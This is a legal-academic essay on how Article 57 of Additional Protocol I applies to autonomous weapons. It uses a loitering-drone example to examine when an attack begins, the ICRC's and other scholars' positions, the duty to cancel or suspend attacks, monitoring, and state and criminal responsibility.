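
Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, but it does not specify when one begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot. But suppose an operator activates a drone at 9:00, and it enters its search area at 9:40, selects a tank at 15:00 and dives on it a minute later. The attack could have begun at any of these four moments.

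Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways of choosing between them. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. With a mine, that could be when a soldier lays it or only when someone walks towards it. With an AWS, it could be when the weapon selects an object to strike, when it first identifies the object as a possible target, or as early as activation, since everything in the area is then potentially in danger. The test therefore doesn't settle the choice, because people can still disagree about what counts as "direct" danger.

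Under the other approach, the attack begins with the human act that triggers the violence. The model is Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps. It repeats part of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it bans indiscriminate "use", which it defines in terms of placing the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues infer that states may have regarded laying a mine as equivalent to an attack. For an AWS, the closest equivalent to laying a mine is activation. Boulanin and colleagues allow one possible exception, for a weapon that starts to search only when it reaches a distant area. Under that exception, the drone's attack might begin at 9:40.

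The mine analogy is useful but limited. A soldier who lays a mine knows where it will explode, whereas the drone's operator knows only the search area. The soldier's side also still has duties after laying the mine, because the same treaty requires fencing, monitoring and other measures to protect civilians. So even if activation starts the attack, the analogy gives planners no reason to stop paying attention at 9:00.

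The United States has argued for a later start to the attack. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, it said that the rules address attacks and not the firing or activation of weapons as such. It argued that a single shot might be only part of an attack, and that activation alone "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". Diego Mauri, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, also relies on the treatment of mine-laying but concludes that an attack occurs when the weapon releases force against a selected target.

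The end of an attack is just as uncertain. It could come when the operator deactivates the weapon, when the weapon runs out of munitions or destroys itself, or when it stops searching.

### What depends on the starting point

Distinction, proportionality and most of the precautions are rules about attacks. The duty of constant care applies throughout the drone's flight, but it is vague, and the starting point may determine how long the more specific duties of planners stay open:

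| If the attack begins | Time in the example | Likely consequence for planners |
|---|---|---|
| On activation | 9:00 | They must verify the target and weigh the harm by 9:00. Later news falls under the duty to cancel or suspend. |
| On entering the search area | 9:40 | They must take account of news that arrives while the drone is on its way. |
| On selecting a target | 15:00 | Their planning duties continue through the search. |
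| On firing | 15:01 | Each strike needs an assessment just before it happens. |

Jonathan Kwik, another scholar whom Sari cites, attributes much of the dispute over the legality of AWS to different ideas of how much a single attack includes. On the narrowest view, each firing is a separate attack, which Kwik thinks would essentially rule out autonomous weapons. This follows if people must assess every attack separately, because someone would then have to step in before each shot.

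The ICRC holds that an attack by an AWS begins at activation, but it still requires the object to be a military objective when the weapon strikes. Planners therefore cannot rely only on the facts at activation. A commander who accepts this view must judge at 9:00 whether the object will be a military objective at 15:01.

The scope of an attack also matters when an operator interrupts a search. Suppose the operator pauses the drone at noon because refugees have entered the area, then resumes at one o'clock. Boulanin and colleagues think a new attack would presumably need new legal assessments, while a suspended attack might not. They add that it can be hard to tell the two apart, for example when a user alters the target profile during the mission. The distinction should not matter much in practice, because the operator paused the drone when the old estimate of civilian harm no longer held,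 and resuming on the same estimate would be hard to defend. If the user has switched the profile from tanks to trucks, the staff have never assessed strikes on trucks.

Under the ICRC's view, one activation can start several attacks, because each time an AWS selects and engages a specific person or object counts as one attack. A drone carrying four missiles could begin four attacks at 9:00, against targets that nobody can yet name. This limits how planners may add up the military advantage. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states measure advantage against the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes on a single composite target, such as an air-defence system, provided that the whole is a finite event with defined limits. If the four missiles hit four unrelated tanks, planners cannot justify killing a family beside a broken-down tank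 by counting the value of destroying another tank that was firing on their troops.

### The ICRC's case for judging every possible strike

In a position published in October 2025 and reissued with small changes in 2026, the ICRC argues that people must judge an attack's lawfulness before activating an autonomous weapon. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean people. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must make the legal judgments, including whether an object is a military objective. They must do so before activation because, by definition, nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated to select or engage a target.

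Before activation, planners do not know what the weapon will strike, when or where. The ICRC therefore requires them to assess every strike the weapon could make, whoever or whatever might trigger it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances.

This test is much stricter than asking whether the search is acceptable on average. As an invented example, suppose a weapon searching for a tank has an 80% chance of striking it in open fields, where staff expect no civilian deaths, a 15% chance of striking it on a farm road, where they expect one, and a 5% chance of striking it beside a market, where they expect twelve. The average is 0.75 deaths, which a commander might well accept for a tank. But under the ICRC's test, the strike beside the market must be lawful too. If twelve deaths would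 be excessive, the staff have to exclude the market from the search area, end the search before the market opens, or choose another weapon.

The same reasoning applies to distinction. The ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if staff activate an AWS against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if they activate it without knowing what else could trigger it. The ICRC accepts that planners can assess these risks only under strict constraints, and its treaty proposals follow from this.

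The ICRC supports its view that attacks begin at activation partly by arguing that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation. This argument is close to circular, and anyone who doubts that people must make every assessment has no reason to accept it. The mine treaty gives the ICRC some independent support, though Mauri's reading shows that the example of mines can also support a later starting point for attacks.

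The ICRC's wording is also stronger than the treaty's, because it wants commanders to "ensure" that every possible strike complies with the law. Sari recounts that one of the ICRC's drafts for Additional Protocol I would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the United Kingdom objected that this was an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and states settled on doing everything feasible. The ICRC limits its present test to reasonably foreseeable changes, which makes the gap between the two standards fairly small. A planner would be at fault for forgetting the weekly market but not for failing to predict a sudden evacuation.

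### Sari's reply: verification needs an actual target

Sari thinks that the ICRC has picked the wrong moment. The argument begins by dividing target verification into four parts:

1. **Gathering information** about the possible target and the situation around it.
2. **Assessing reliability**, which includes asking whether a source is accurate and recent enough.
3. **Legal characterization**, or deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective.
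4. **Individuation**, or confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the earlier work was about.

Article 57 expressly mentions only legal characterization. Sari derives the other parts from the word "verify", the drafting history and military practice. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, for instance, lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information first among the feasible precautions.

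Next, Sari argues that the duty applies to the object actually struck, not to its category. The treaty tells attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Establishing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. International judges have reasoned similarly. At the trial of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav commander, for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the court did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander at Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the character of the zones where they took place. These rulings make it harder to justify approving a whole search area as a target. But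 they concerned people who shelled cities, so they do not settle whether a machine may complete the check on a particular object.

The duty to verify a target also continues until the strike. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals require attackers to keep reassessing a target until they attack, even after it is on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. In ordinary targeting, the crew complete verification by positively identifying the target just before firing.

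An AWS has no individual target at activation, so nobody can verify one beforehand. The staff finish the legal characterization when they approve tanks as a category. The drone then gathers more information and confirms, to the required level of confidence, that a particular object fits that category. Sari concludes that verification remains incomplete until then.

Several other duties also have to wait. The proportionality rule covers attacks on a specific military objective, and in Sari's view it does not apply until the weapon has chosen one. Until then, nobody can know the target's surroundings or the value of destroying it. Sari applies the same reasoning to the duties to minimise civilian harm and to choose, from several similar targets, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. Planners remain responsible for all of these duties, but they cannot fully meet them at 9:00.

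The claim about proportionality goes too far. The rule concerns expected harm, and people can form an expectation about a target they have not yet identified. If the whole search area is empty desert, staff can expect almost no civilian harm wherever the tank is. If half of the possible strikes would be in a crowded town, they know that at launch too. On Sari's reading, the rule would not yet apply to the launch decision in either case. It makes more sense to require an assessment before launch and treat it as provisional until the weapon finds a target. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, would accept a proportionality calculation made wholly at the planning stage only for weapons that cannot loiter and that carry out deliberate, preplanned missions. These conditions would exclude the drone, though the desert example suggests that the surroundings matter as much as the ability to loiter.

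### Does Sari's dilemma defeat the ICRC's position?

Sari uses the four-part analysis to argue that the ICRC must either conclude that no AWS could comply with the law or accept that a machine may perform part of a legal assessment. The first conclusion follows if people must make every legal judgment before activation and if confirming the individual target is part of a legal judgment. The ICRC does not believe this conclusion, since it proposes to ban only some AWS and restrict the rest. To accept the second option, it would have to give up its general claim that only people may make legal assessments.

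The argument succeeds against the ICRC's broadest statements, but the ICRC's paper also supports a narrower position. Under that position, only people may judge whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. A commander could decide at 9:00 that any object in the area that emits a certain radar signal before noon will be a lawful target. The weapon would then identify the object that fits this description, and the commander would have made the legal judgment about that object without knowing which one it was.

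Sari's own account of the Harpy helps the ICRC's argument. Because the hostile signal itself defines the category, Sari describes a match as a direct application of the operator's legal decision, requiring no separate judgment about the object's identity. The ICRC can therefore call the match a technical task. Sari could correctly reply that the match is still part of the duty to verify, but the ICRC could accept this and still insist that a person must decide whether the match is good enough for this area and this period.

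This defence works only if a match nearly settles whether the object is a lawful target. It fails for a weapon that looks for trucks carrying soldiers, because a match does not show who is inside. Deciding that takes a further judgment, and after activation only the weapon is there to make it. Sari's dilemma is therefore strongest against weapons that the ICRC already wants to rule out, and weakest against those that look for radars and warships.

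Even with a radar, a match does not account for nearby civilians or the strike's military value at that moment. The ICRC's best answer is that people must forecast both before activation and then, where feasible, keep checking the forecast. It already says that advance instructions are not enough on their own, and it wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate the weapon. But this answer requires the ICRC to drop one of its premises, because a person who can watch the area and stop the weapon can make some legal assessments after activation. The ICRC's position would be stronger if it said that people must be able to justify the whole search at activation and must keep that justification up to date.

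### Acting in advance within set limits

Other lawyers put less weight on the moment of activation. According to Sari, Marco Sassòli agrees that all the rules are addressed to people. But he sees nothing to stop planners from being far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters within which the weapon attacks and make sure that it has the information needed to apply them. That information may have to include more than a target profile. A profile of a tank gives a drone what it needs to recognise one, but if the drone's parameters include "no strikes after a ceasefire", it also needs some way to receive news of the ceasefire.

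Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, concluded in 2018 that the duty to take precautions raises valid concerns about autonomous weapons but that their use will probably be lawful in many circumstances. Some American military lawyers favour preparing a weapon for such use by setting a ceiling on civilian harm for each type of target. A commander might decide that destroying a tank in heavy fighting generally justifies a risk to one civilian, and the weapon would not attack if it estimated that more civilians were at risk. The commander would have made the value judgment beforehand, and the weapon would only have to estimate the harm and compare it with the ceiling.

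The ceiling can also go out of date, because the value of destroying a tank changes with the battle. Supporters of ceilings would therefore make them either very low or adjustable during the operation. A very low ceiling gives more protection but stops more of the drone's attacks. Both kinds require the weapon to count the civilians, and an adjustable one also requires a link to the drone and someone to follow the battle.

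Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues instead that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine performs the analysis Article 57 prescribes. He would judge weapons by the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best that humans could manage. He notes that states have not agreed to require human control, and quotes a 2019 speech in which Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, denied that human control is an end in itself.

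Jensen also answers the worry that nobody would be accountable. Those who "plan or decide" include commanders at every level who send the weapon into battle, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve it. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show that responsibility is already spread this way. A fighter pilot attacks through bad weather without seeing the target, relying on a targeting cell's legal review, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not verify everything personally. But the targeting cell had examined a specific target, whereas nobody has done so when a weapon is sent to search for tanks.

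Jensen shows that there may be no general ban on machine judgment, because states have not reached a consensus. He leaves open whether any machine can do the analysis well enough, and he expects machines to match people only in the future. In his view, attackers must keep applying the law until launch even if the plan is finished, and an AWS must be able to cancel or suspend an attack if new evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors.

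William Boothby, a British writer on the law of weapons whom Sari cites, similarly reads Article 57 as leaving open whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. He reasons that if no person has been able to ensure compliance in advance, the weapon itself must make the necessary determinations. But he doubts that weapons will be able to do so for the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. He adds that an attacker should use a crewed mission if it could verify the target and an autonomous one could not. Boothby's reading of the treaty is much more permissive than the ICRC's, but a commander who followed his advice would use AWS in much the same places as one who followed the ICRC's.

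Sari and the ICRC nearly agree on the choice of weapon too. The ICRC holds that using an AWS can't excuse skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires human involvement if people could verify a target more reliably than the machine. He makes an exception if involving them would slow the attack so much that its military advantage almost disappeared. This exception suits a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it is harder to invoke for a drone that has spent six hours looking for a tank, unless the tank is about to escape or open fire.

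### The view that the law demands discretion

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that machines cannot take over these duties. As Sari summarises their view, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion, and AWS are unlawful because automated systems cannot do so. Better sensors would not resolve this objection, because a drone that recognised tanks perfectly might still be unable to decide that a particular lawful strike would be pointless or cruel.

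Their position avoids Sari's dilemma because they accept the conclusion that the ICRC resists. But it is hard to reconcile with what states do. Many states operate the Phalanx, and the draft text in the UN talks would prohibit some AWS and regulate the others, which would make little sense if all AWS were already illegal. Sari also points out that Article 57 does not expressly require a person to carry out each step. Mauri thinks that the related argument about judging a target's status "proves too much" and is an objection to the present state of technology.

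Discretion may still matter under the rule on doubt, which requires attackers to presume that people, houses and schools are civilian in doubtful cases. Damian Copeland, another author whom Sari cites, argues that words such as "doubt" refer to human thinking, so a state may require people to apply the rule. Sari replies that a weapon gives effect to the presumption if it does not fire when its confidence in a match is too low. The planner then has to set the minimum confidence level before launch, and states disagree about what it should be. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, whereas France and Spain require reasonable certainty.

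Sari's reply has another problem. A confidence score measures how closely an object resembles the target profile, which may differ from the probability that the object is a lawful target. A drone may identify a truck with 99% confidence without any evidence that the truck is carrying soldiers. For a tank or a hostile radar, the two measures are nearly the same, so a confidence threshold can largely account for doubt about whether the target is lawful.

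### Three ways to meet duties that arise after activation

If some duties remain open once the weapon is active, someone or something has to meet them. Sari sets out three options.

**People make the assessment.** The drone finds a tank, sends its sensor data to an operator and waits while the operator weighs the harm to civilians. The operator can use information that the drone lacks, such as news of a ceasefire. Sari's main reservation is that the tank may drive off during the wait. The operator also needs a working link and a picture of the surroundings. A weapon that detects only radar signals can't provide that picture.

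**The weapon makes the assessment.** This keeps the attack fast and requires no link at the moment of the strike. But Sari notes that nearly everyone agrees proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and considers present AI systems incapable of the value judgments it requires. A preset ceiling on harm makes the task easier because the weapon only has to estimate the harm and compare it with the ceiling, though commanders still have to keep the ceiling up to date.

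**The weapon withdraws if civilians may be affected.** If the drone detects people near the tank, it breaks off and either keeps searching or ends the mission, without weighing civilian harm against military advantage. This requires less advanced technology, and if the drone withdraws by mistake, the attacker loses a target but no civilians are killed. Sari objects that such a weapon would be of limited military use. In a village, almost any strike could damage a house, a parked car or a water pipe, so a drone that avoided all harm to civilian property might never strike there. An enemy who knew the rule could also protect tanks by parking them next to houses.

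For a drone without a reliable link, withdrawal is still the easiest of the three to defend, but it does not protect against changes that the drone's sensors miss.

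## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

A drone that withdraws whenever it detects civilians may still strike a tank an hour after a ceasefire, even though its operator has heard the news on the radio. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I deals with information that arrives after people have made their plan. It provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that:

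- the target is not a military objective;
- the target has special protection, as hospitals do; or
- the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

Article 57(2)(b) does not list a ceasefire among the reasons to cancel or suspend an attack. A tank is still military by nature during a ceasefire, so an operator who lets a drone attack it breaks the ceasefire but does not clearly break Article 57(2)(b). The best argument that the rule applies is that a tank counts as a military objective only if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Destroying a tank may offer no such advantage if the war has really ended. The argument is much weaker if the two sides have only agreed to a three-hour pause to collect the wounded, because the tank will soon be back in action.

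The duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not apply to every increase in expected civilian harm. Suppose staff planned to destroy a tank expecting no civilian deaths, and now expect one. If they would have approved the attack even with that death, it may go ahead, though the separate duty to minimise civilian harm could require the operator to wait until the civilian has walked past.

Suspending an attack, rather than cancelling it, gives the attacker time to find out more or to let a danger pass. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives an example of both from NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes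 and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. After reports that the convoy included civilian vehicles, NATO cancelled the attack. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts but could still be liable for not doubting sooner.

Doubt can be enough to suspend an attack. According to Quéguiner, if an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre find a red cross on its roof, they must hold their fire, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. If none comes, they may not attack. The Australian military manual uses the same example. A drone without a communications link can't request confirmation, so its only safe response to doubt is to cancel the strike.

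### Why the rule names nobody

Article 57(2)(a) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it binds. An earlier version, proposed by the ICRC in 1973, placed the duty on those who launch the attack, who "shall, if possible, cancel or suspend it". The planners already had duties, and the ICRC gave two reasons for adding another at the launch: the planners' observations might have been partly wrong, and the circumstances might since have changed profoundly. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade illustrates the first reason, and the strike on the train at Grdelica illustrates the second.

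The final text left out both "those who launch an attack" and "if possible". Because it doesn't specify who must act, Quéguiner reads it as binding at every level of command, which is useful when the people who plan an attack are not the people who carry it out. States were nervous about spreading responsibility this widely. According to Jensen, Switzerland, supported by several other delegations, criticised the phrase "those who plan or decide" because it could burden junior personnel with their superiors' decisions. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it addressed a similar worry by declaring that the duty to cancel or suspend "only extends to those who have the authority and practical possibility" to do so.

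That declaration makes sense for individuals, but it could leave nobody in breach. For example, an infantry patrol might see refugees settle beside a broken-down tank in an area that a drone is searching. The patrol can't stop the drone, and the operator, who can, doesn't know about the refugees.

Customary law deals with this better. Rule 19 in the ICRC's study of custom requires "each party to the conflict" to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack on much the same grounds. The patrol and the operator belong to the same party, and "everything feasible" presumably includes giving the patrol a way to reach the operator. At Kunduz, headquarters knew that a hospital was under fire but took too long to realize that the gunship was attacking it. That failure would be easier to judge by this standard than by asking whether any one officer had both the knowledge and the power to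 act.

Rule 19 also restores much of the limit that negotiators removed from Article 57(2)(b) when they deleted "if possible". As written, a party breaches the article whenever an attack continues after it has become apparent that the attack is unlawful. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual is closer to Rule 19, since it treats cancelling or suspending an attack in response to new information as one of several feasible precautions. The article and Rule 19 usually lead to the same result, because a lawyer is unlikely to blame a gun crew for failing to stop a shell it has already fired. The results differ more when an attacker has chosen a weapon that nobody can call back.

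### What "becomes apparent" means when nobody is watching

The rule doesn't specify to whom the facts must become apparent. In 1977 this seemed to need no explanation, because a pilot, gunner or observer was usually looking at the target or talking to someone who was. A loitering drone may search for hours without anyone watching its video, and there are at least three ways to apply the rule to it.

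The most natural reading is that the facts must become apparent to a person. This fits the US manual's position that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. But it gives operators a reason not to watch, because an operator who switches off the video at the start of the search never sees any civilians and so has no duty to stop. Quéguiner rejects "wilful blindness", but in the case of a tank driver who, unlike this operator, sees fleeing civilians shelter under the bridge that the driver has orders to destroy. The driver may not assume that the planners allowed for them, and must at least suspend the attack until the civilians can leave or someone confirms the order.

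Alternatively, a fact might count as apparent once the weapon holds the data. If the drone's camera records refugees around the tank, their presence is arguably apparent even if nobody sees the video. This fits Jensen's view that an AWS must be able to cancel an attack on evidence from its own sensors. But a camera may record people whom the software can't recognise as people, and it is odd to call their presence apparent to such a machine. This reading also gives manufacturers a reason to leave out the camera, since the duty would then apply in fewer cases.

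A broader reading covers anything that would have been apparent to someone who had taken feasible steps to look. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of armed conflict, similarly says that the parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The broader reading removes the incentive not to look, but it stretches the usual meaning of "apparent", which is something a person can see rather than something they would have found by searching. Rule 19 helps less here than it first seems to, because its phrase "everything feasible" applies to stopping an attack, not to finding out that it should be stopped.

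The readings give different answers in some quite ordinary situations:

| Before the strike | Apparent to a person? | Apparent from the weapon's data? | Apparent to anyone who took feasible steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator saw refugees on the drone's video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The drone recorded refugees, but nobody watched | No | Yes, if its software could recognise people | Yes, if someone could have watched |
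| Headquarters heard about the refugees, but the drone never detected them | Yes | No | Yes |
| A spare surveillance drone would have shown the refugees, but nobody sent it | No | No | Yes |
| The refugees were in a cellar and nobody could have known | No | No | No |

If the facts that require an attack to be cancelled or suspended must be apparent to a person, Article 57(2)(b) creates no duty to monitor for them. If it is enough that the weapon's data show them, the article requires a weapon that can act on what it detects, but not a human observer. Only the broadest reading of the article requires a person to watch for such facts.

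It seems better to keep the ordinary meaning of "apparent" and base the duty to check on another part of Article 57. An operator who never checked would then have broken a different duty from one who saw the refugees and did nothing. The refugees die in both cases, but the two operators are not equally to blame, and a criminal court would treat them very differently.

### Whether constant care requires monitoring

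The duty of constant care is the obvious rule to consider. Some lawyers regard it as an aspiration that becomes binding only through more specific duties. Quéguiner argues that it must be able to create obligations of its own, because it also applies outside attacks, for example to troop movements before any fighting.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's restatement of the law on cyber operations, contains the strongest statement that constant care includes monitoring. Jensen, a member of the group, quotes its view that the duty calls for "situational awareness at all times", not just during preparation. The manual doesn't bind states, and the group was considering computer networks, but it based its conclusion on the word "constant", which applies to drones too.

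Sari also reads the requirement to verify targets as continuing until the strike. Quéguiner expects attackers to update their information if time has passed since the planning. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and to direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets during operations. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, an attacker who cannot see the target, because it is far away or the attack is at night, should be even more cautious.

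None of these authorities specifies how often a commander must check. That depends on what is feasible and on what could change. While a drone is searching an empty desert, it may be enough for someone to listen for new orders and news of a ceasefire. If the drone is over a town and already sends back live video, having nobody watch it would be hard to defend. Between those extremes, occasional checks may be quite effective, as hourly checks were in the illustrative model. Feasibility also depends on what else the equipment is needed for, since a commander with only one surveillance aircraft may need it to protect troops under fire.

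States have not agreed that any of this requires a person to be involved in real time. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2023 SIPRI study by Bruun, Bo and Goussac that drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts, reports that a number of states infer such a requirement, mainly from the duty to cancel or suspend. Germany took the opposite view in a 2020 paper for the UN talks, arguing that people need not exercise physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and in line with the law, the rules of engagement and their own intentions.

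The German test works well for malfunctions but is less convincing for outdated plans, because a drone can do exactly what its users foresaw and still kill people who arrived after the users stopped looking. To have sufficient assurance about a 24-hour search of a populated area, the users would also need assurance about who is in the area. They could get it by keeping civilians out or by checking regularly, which brings back much of the duty to monitor.

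### Are weapons that cannot be recalled unlawful?

Monitoring doesn't help the refugees if nobody can stop the drone. On a strict view, an attacker who launches a weapon that can't be recalled has made it impossible to obey Article 57(2)(b), and so has broken the rule or at least arranged to break it. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts at the SIPRI workshop argued along these lines, saying that states developing AWS have to select ones that preserve the user's ability to take precautions, especially to cancel or suspend an attack. Others saw a fail-safe as simply a characteristic that a commander weighs when choosing a weapon. On their view, a weapon that no one can stop may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

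The comparison with older weapons favours the second group. Bullets, artillery shells and unguided bombs can't be recalled once fired or dropped, and states have never treated them as unlawful for that reason. If Article 57(2)(b) banned every weapon that its user can't stop, it would have outlawed weapons that most of the states negotiating it relied on. The drafting history also counts against a ban. Before the 1973 draft, some experts the ICRC consulted wanted weapons that could seriously harm civilians to carry a safety device that would make them harmless if their users lost control of them. The ICRC's draft article on precautions didn't include this requirement.

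States have set time limits on uncontrolled weapons before. The ICRC cites the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines as an early example. The treaty required a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. This precedent shows that such a limit is practicable, but also that states thought they needed a specific treaty to impose one.

However, the comparison between shells and loitering drones is limited. Little can change in the minute before a shell lands, so being unable to recall it matters far less than being unable to recall a drone during a day-long search. Long-range missiles fall between the two.

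Precision weapons can also make it possible to stop an attack after release. At a press briefing on 18 April 1999, NATO described a pilot who had launched a weapon at an enemy radar and then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods. Quéguiner cites this as evidence that the duty to cancel or suspend can apply even after munitions are in the air. The pilot could not have redirected an unguided bomb, so the duty applies in more situations as weapons become easier to control.

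The ICRC's main argument therefore concerns the choice of weapon. It holds that if an attacker could feasibly have used a weapon that allows someone to intervene, the rules on precautions may require that weapon, whether it is a different AWS or not an AWS at all. This argument relies on the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so it avoids the difficulty of reading a ban into Article 57(2)(b). It also addresses the defence that cancelling was impossible, because the commander's earlier choice of weapon made it impossible.

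Whether an attacker must use a weapon it can recall depends on which weapons it owns. Quéguiner, writing about precision-guided bombs, concludes that states have no duty to buy the most accurate weapons on the market, even if they can afford them, but must use those they have where practically possible. By the same reasoning, an army with two kinds of loitering munition, only one of which accepts a stop command, would normally have to use that one over a town. An army that owns only the kind without a stop command would not break the law merely by using it, but would have to limit its use to places and periods in which an attack is unlikely to need cancelling, or choose a different weapon.

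Armies can have good reasons not to use a radio link. An enemy may jam it, trace it to the launch crew or try to send false commands. These military considerations count in deciding what is feasible, but they justify going without a link only when the danger is real in the particular operation. If a launch crew fears detection only during the first ten minutes, that danger does not justify cutting contact for the next ten hours.

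An army could avoid the duty to cancel or suspend an attack by buying only weapons that it cannot recall. The duty of constant care might apply to procurement, but the workshop experts disagreed about whether duties on attacks or operations have any bearing on design. The ICRC would close this loophole through design standards. Under these standards, users should be able to monitor an AWS and deactivate it in time, and where they can't, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC does not propose to ban every weapon that lacks a recall command, so its position is closer to that of the workshop's more permissive experts than its statements about human control suggest.

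### Whether a weapon can cancel its own attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires that the attack be cancelled, and its wording would allow a machine to do this. Germany has argued that a weapon may deactivate itself if necessary, so a person need not do it. If the drone detects people around the tank and breaks off the attack, those people survive. It would be strange to call this a violation just because no officer cancelled the attack.

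An attacker who has installed an automatic abort may still have to do more. The ICRC says that a feature such as self-deactivation does not "in and of itself" amount to taking all feasible precautions. This is convincing where the abort covers only some of the reasons to stop. A drone that breaks off when it detects people nearby can't respond to the news that the tank's crew surrendered by radio. If the operator learns of the surrender and could send a stop command, the automatic abort does not excuse failing to send it.

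If a drone aborts an attack and goes straight back to searching, it has cancelled only one strike, and whatever made that strike unlawful may affect the rest of the search too. If a column of refugees has reached the first tank, it will probably reach the next one on the same road. A person who learned of the column would suspend the whole search. A drone that checks each target separately may keep returning to the road until its camera fails to detect someone near a tank and it attacks.

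An automatic check may be the only possible way to cancel an attack by a defensive gun that has a few seconds to act, and an attacker who has installed a good check has probably met the duty. When a drone has hours to search and a working link, the check is a useful addition to a person who can intervene. If the link fails during the flight, the automatic check may again be the only feasible way to cancel, so the attacker should consider its limits before the launch.

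### State responsibility for an outdated strike

Suppose nobody stopped the drone. At 15:01 it struck the tank and killed 20 refugees who had arrived at noon, far more deaths than its users could have justified. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. The refugees' families would need to show a breach, for example that someone could feasibly have checked the area and did not, but they would not need to show that any individual wanted the result.

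In 2004, the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission decided a comparable case, in which Eritrean aircraft had bombed a neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in June 1998. The commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, though it did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians. It also criticised Eritrea for not taking appropriate steps afterwards to prevent a recurrence. By that reasoning, an army whose drone had once struck on an outdated plan would find it harder to defend a second strike with the same settings.

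Such a death is not always a breach of the law. Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that an incident is not a violation if it resulted from an error or malfunction that nobody intended or foresaw, and if the party had taken enough care. States have not settled how much care is enough. An attacker will struggle to claim that the refugees' arrival was wholly unforeseen, since anyone who launches a drone on a day-long flight knows that people move. The dispute would probably be about whether the attacker took enough care, and the attacker would hold most of the evidence, including the flight data and the record of who was told what.

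### Criminal responsibility of the planner

Individuals face criminal liability on much narrower grounds. Two war crimes in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, come closest to the example: intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The second doesn't apply in internal conflicts. The Statute contains no crime of failing to take precautions or to cancel an attack.

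The planner activated the drone at nine, when the area around the tank was empty. The crime of excessive harm depends on what the attacker knew when launching the attack, so news that arrived at noon can't make the planner guilty for activating the drone at nine. Some lawyers argue that an attack begins later than activation. A court that agreed might consider what the planner knew at that later time, but the planner was no longer doing anything by then.

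A planner who knew that the plan could go out of date is a harder case. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have read this as requiring near certainty. In the illustrative model, a plan for a 24-hour search has about a one-in-five chance of being out of date by the time of the strike. A planner who accepted that risk for a search over a town might be reckless, but would not be nearly certain that civilians would die.

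Other courts could go further. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this includes recklessness. A national court that followed this ruling could convict a planner who saw the risk and ignored it. It would still need evidence that the planner took a risk with civilians' lives, rather than made a forecast that turned out badly.

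### The supervisor who did nothing

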